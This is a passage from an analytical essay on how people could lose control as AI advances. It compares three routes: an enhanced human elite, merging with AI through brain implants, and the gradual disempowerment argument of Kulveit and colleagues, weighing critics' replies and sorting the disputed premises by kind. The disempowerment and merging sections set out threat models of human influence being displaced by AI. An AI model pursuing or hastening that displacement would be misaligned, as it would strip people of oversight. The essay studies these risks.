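Those who fear an enhanced elite, as Vinge did, argue that intelligence helps people gain wealth and influence, that only a minority will be strongly enhanced at first, and that this minority could use its advantage to stop everyone else from catching up. They conclude that most people would have little control over society's institutions, though they might still control their own decisions and their AI assistants.

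The danger depends heavily on the size of the gain. The table shows what would happen if 1% of a generation received enhancement, assuming their IQs were otherwise typical and as spread out as everyone else's.

| Average gain for the enhanced 1% | Share of them with an IQ above 145 | Their share of everyone above 145 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 1% |
| 5 points | 0.38% | 3% |
| 15 points | 2.3% | 15% |
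| 30 points | 16% | 54% |

If 1% of people were enhanced, a gain of 5 IQ points would hardly change who the most intelligent people are, but a gain of 30 points would make the enhanced more than half of all people with an IQ above 145. Benson-Tilsen's version of strong enhancement would therefore create a much greater danger of elite control than anything clinics can now offer.

He considers several ways this could go wrong. If few people have access, those willing to break society's rules might capture the technology. An early group of enhanced people might form a close community whose members make the same mistakes and fail to correct one another. Society might also trust this group too much, and unenhanced people might lose faith that they have any say in the future.

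He thinks wide access is the best remedy. He argues that moral majorities usually regulate people who break moral norms, and that enhancing everyone would strengthen the majority too. But equal access would not create equality immediately. Genetic methods would not enhance the adults writing the laws, and older children would miss out on improvements made after their birth. The first families to benefit might have a lead of a decade or more.

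The elite argument also depends on very intelligent people being able to turn their intelligence into power. Votes, wealth, armies and personal loyalty matter too, and the most intelligent people alive today do not run most countries. If intelligence is only weakly related to strategic competence, an enhanced minority would be less likely to take control. It would also be less likely to fulfil Yudkowsky's hope that it would save everyone from dangerous AI.

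### Merging with AI

Elon Musk and others who hope to keep pace with AI through brain implants argue that AI will surpass unaided people, but that people closely linked to it will share its abilities and so stay relevant. A faster connection may not improve thinking, however, because communication is only a small part of most mental work. Even if a person and an AI system could exchange thoughts instantly, the AI might still make most of the decisions.

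Consider a person and an AI system that each estimate some quantity, such as next year's sales. Suppose their errors are independent, neither is biased, and the errors have standard deviations *h* for the person and *m* for the machine. The most accurate weighted average of the two estimates gives the person a weight of

*m*²/(*h*² + *m*²)

When a person's and a machine's estimates have independent errors, the most accurate way to average them gives more weight to the one with smaller errors. If their errors are equally large, the person's estimate gets half the weight. If the machine's errors are half as large as the person's, the person's estimate gets 20%, and if they are a tenth as large, it gets about 1%. Someone who wants the most accurate answer then has almost no reason to consult their own judgement. In practice people may keep more influence than these weights suggest, but experiments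 on human-AI teams have found that when the AI is better, the combination tends to do worse than the AI alone.

Human checks also slow down a human-AI combination. If an AI system takes one second to reach a decision and a person takes ten seconds to check it, each checked decision takes 11 times as long as one the AI makes alone. In financial trading or war, competitors would have a strong incentive to skip the check.

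Supporters of merging can reply that people would still choose the goals. This reply has some merit, because a machine that makes more accurate estimates cannot simply improve on a person's choice of goals. A manager who leaves the details to a capable assistant can still decide what the business is for. But the reply assumes that the AI part would faithfully serve the person's goals. Merging therefore does not avoid the alignment problem, because engineers would have to solve at least part of it before merging could protect anyone.

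It would also matter who controlled the machine part. A company that could update it remotely could change how its users think. Users might find it hard to notice a change in a system they experienced as part of their own mind. Current implants predict what users intend, which is harmless as long as the user can see and undo a mistake. But if a later device suggested a desire, the user might not recognise it as a suggestion.

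### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control without any malicious person, enhanced elite or disobedient machine. This is the claim that Kulveit and colleagues defend, in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

- Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and thinking.
- AI will replace much of this work and thinking, because it will be cheaper and better.
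- Institutions will then have less reason to serve people, and people will have fewer ways to influence them.
- Losses in one area will make losses in others worse, for example when companies that need few workers use their profits to influence the law.
- People could therefore lose their influence permanently, even if each AI system does what its user asks.

Tools that help every user could still leave everyone worse off. Suppose a person gains 100 units of benefit by delegating a job to AI, but doing so reduces people's collective influence by an amount worth 150 units, spread evenly over a million people. The person who delegates bears almost none of that loss, so delegating is worthwhile for them. If all one million people do the same, each gains 100 units and loses 150, even though nobody has made a mistake and no AI system has disobeyed anyone. One person could not avoid the loss by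 refusing to delegate, because nearly all of it comes from other people's choices.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the influence people lose when a company stops employing them. Kulveit and colleagues support the premise about dependence by comparing AI with natural resources. Governments funded by oil depend less on taxing their citizens' work and can more easily ignore what those citizens want. The comparison is suggestive, but not every oil-rich state ignores its citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where a government gets its money. But Norway still needs its people as workers and taxpayers, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state hardly needed its people at all.

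Cognitive enhancement would offer limited protection. More intelligent workers would remain useful for longer, but a one-time gain would only delay their replacement if AI kept improving. Enhancement might help more if it helped people see the collective cost and agree on rules to prevent it. In the example, a rule that charged everyone 150 units for delegating would remove the incentive to delegate.

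*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that people would notice and resist. Petr Jedlička, its author, says accounts such as Kulveit and colleagues' include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process, such as protests, strikes and political movements. He compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which a belief about the future changes the future whether or not the belief was accurate. If enough people expect AI to make them powerless, they may act before it does. He does not find this reassuring, because the resulting conflict could itself be severe. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that expectations of advanced AI could cause before the AI arrives.

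Resistance works best while institutions still need the people who resist. A strike hurts an employer who cannot replace the strikers, but an employer with capable AI might not need to negotiate. People would therefore have to act before they lost much of their bargaining power, perhaps while most of them were still enjoying the benefits of AI.

There may be more time to act than forecasts of AI capabilities suggest. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform. They also report a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked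 answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in one of their first open-ended tests.

An earlier work by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), predicted that AI would take decades to transform the economy and society. It also predicted that control would stay mainly with people and organisations, and that a growing share of people's jobs would consist of controlling AI. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), likewise doubt that artificial general intelligence will make truly "post-human" bureaucracy possible.

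These views conflict with gradual disempowerment less than they first appear to. Slow change gives people time to notice problems and reform their institutions, but a slow loss of influence can still become permanent. Kapoor and colleagues also want dramatic institutional change. The main disagreement is over whether organisations will continue to depend on people. Workers who oversee AI will keep much of the bargaining power that their labour gives them now if they have real power to refuse, but they will have little influence if their job is to approve decisions they can't understand.

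### Which disputed premises are empirical

Some of these disagreements are about facts that people could in principle observe. Others depend on what counts as a benefit, as a person's own decision or as an acceptable loss of freedom, so experiments alone could not settle them.

| Disputed premise | Kind of question |
|---|---|
| Enhancement speeds up safety research more than capability research | Empirical |
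| More intelligent people are more likely to recognise the dangers of AI and act on them | Empirical |
| Lessons from weaker AI apply to superhuman AI | Empirical, but a direct test could be catastrophic |
| Defences will improve enough to offset the growing number of people able to cause mass harm | Empirical |
| Causing harm is easier than doing an equal amount of good | Partly empirical; depends on what counts as an equal benefit |
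| Better reasoning makes people behave more morally | Partly empirical; depends on what counts as moral |
| Strong enhancement would give a minority lasting power over everyone else | Empirical |
| A decision by the machine part of a merged mind belongs to the person | Conceptual |
| Institutions neglect people whose work they do not need | Empirical |
| People will resist before their loss of influence becomes permanent | Empirical |
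| Preventing catastrophe would justify compulsory moral enhancement | A question of values |

Some of the empirical premises can be tested sooner than others. Researchers could study now whether people with higher IQs are more likely to work on AI safety, although a correlation would not show how enhanced people would behave. They could also study how a government's treatment of citizens varies with its need for their taxes. Nobody can test whether a 30-point IQ gain would produce a ruling elite until some people have had such a gain, and by then the potential elite would already exist.
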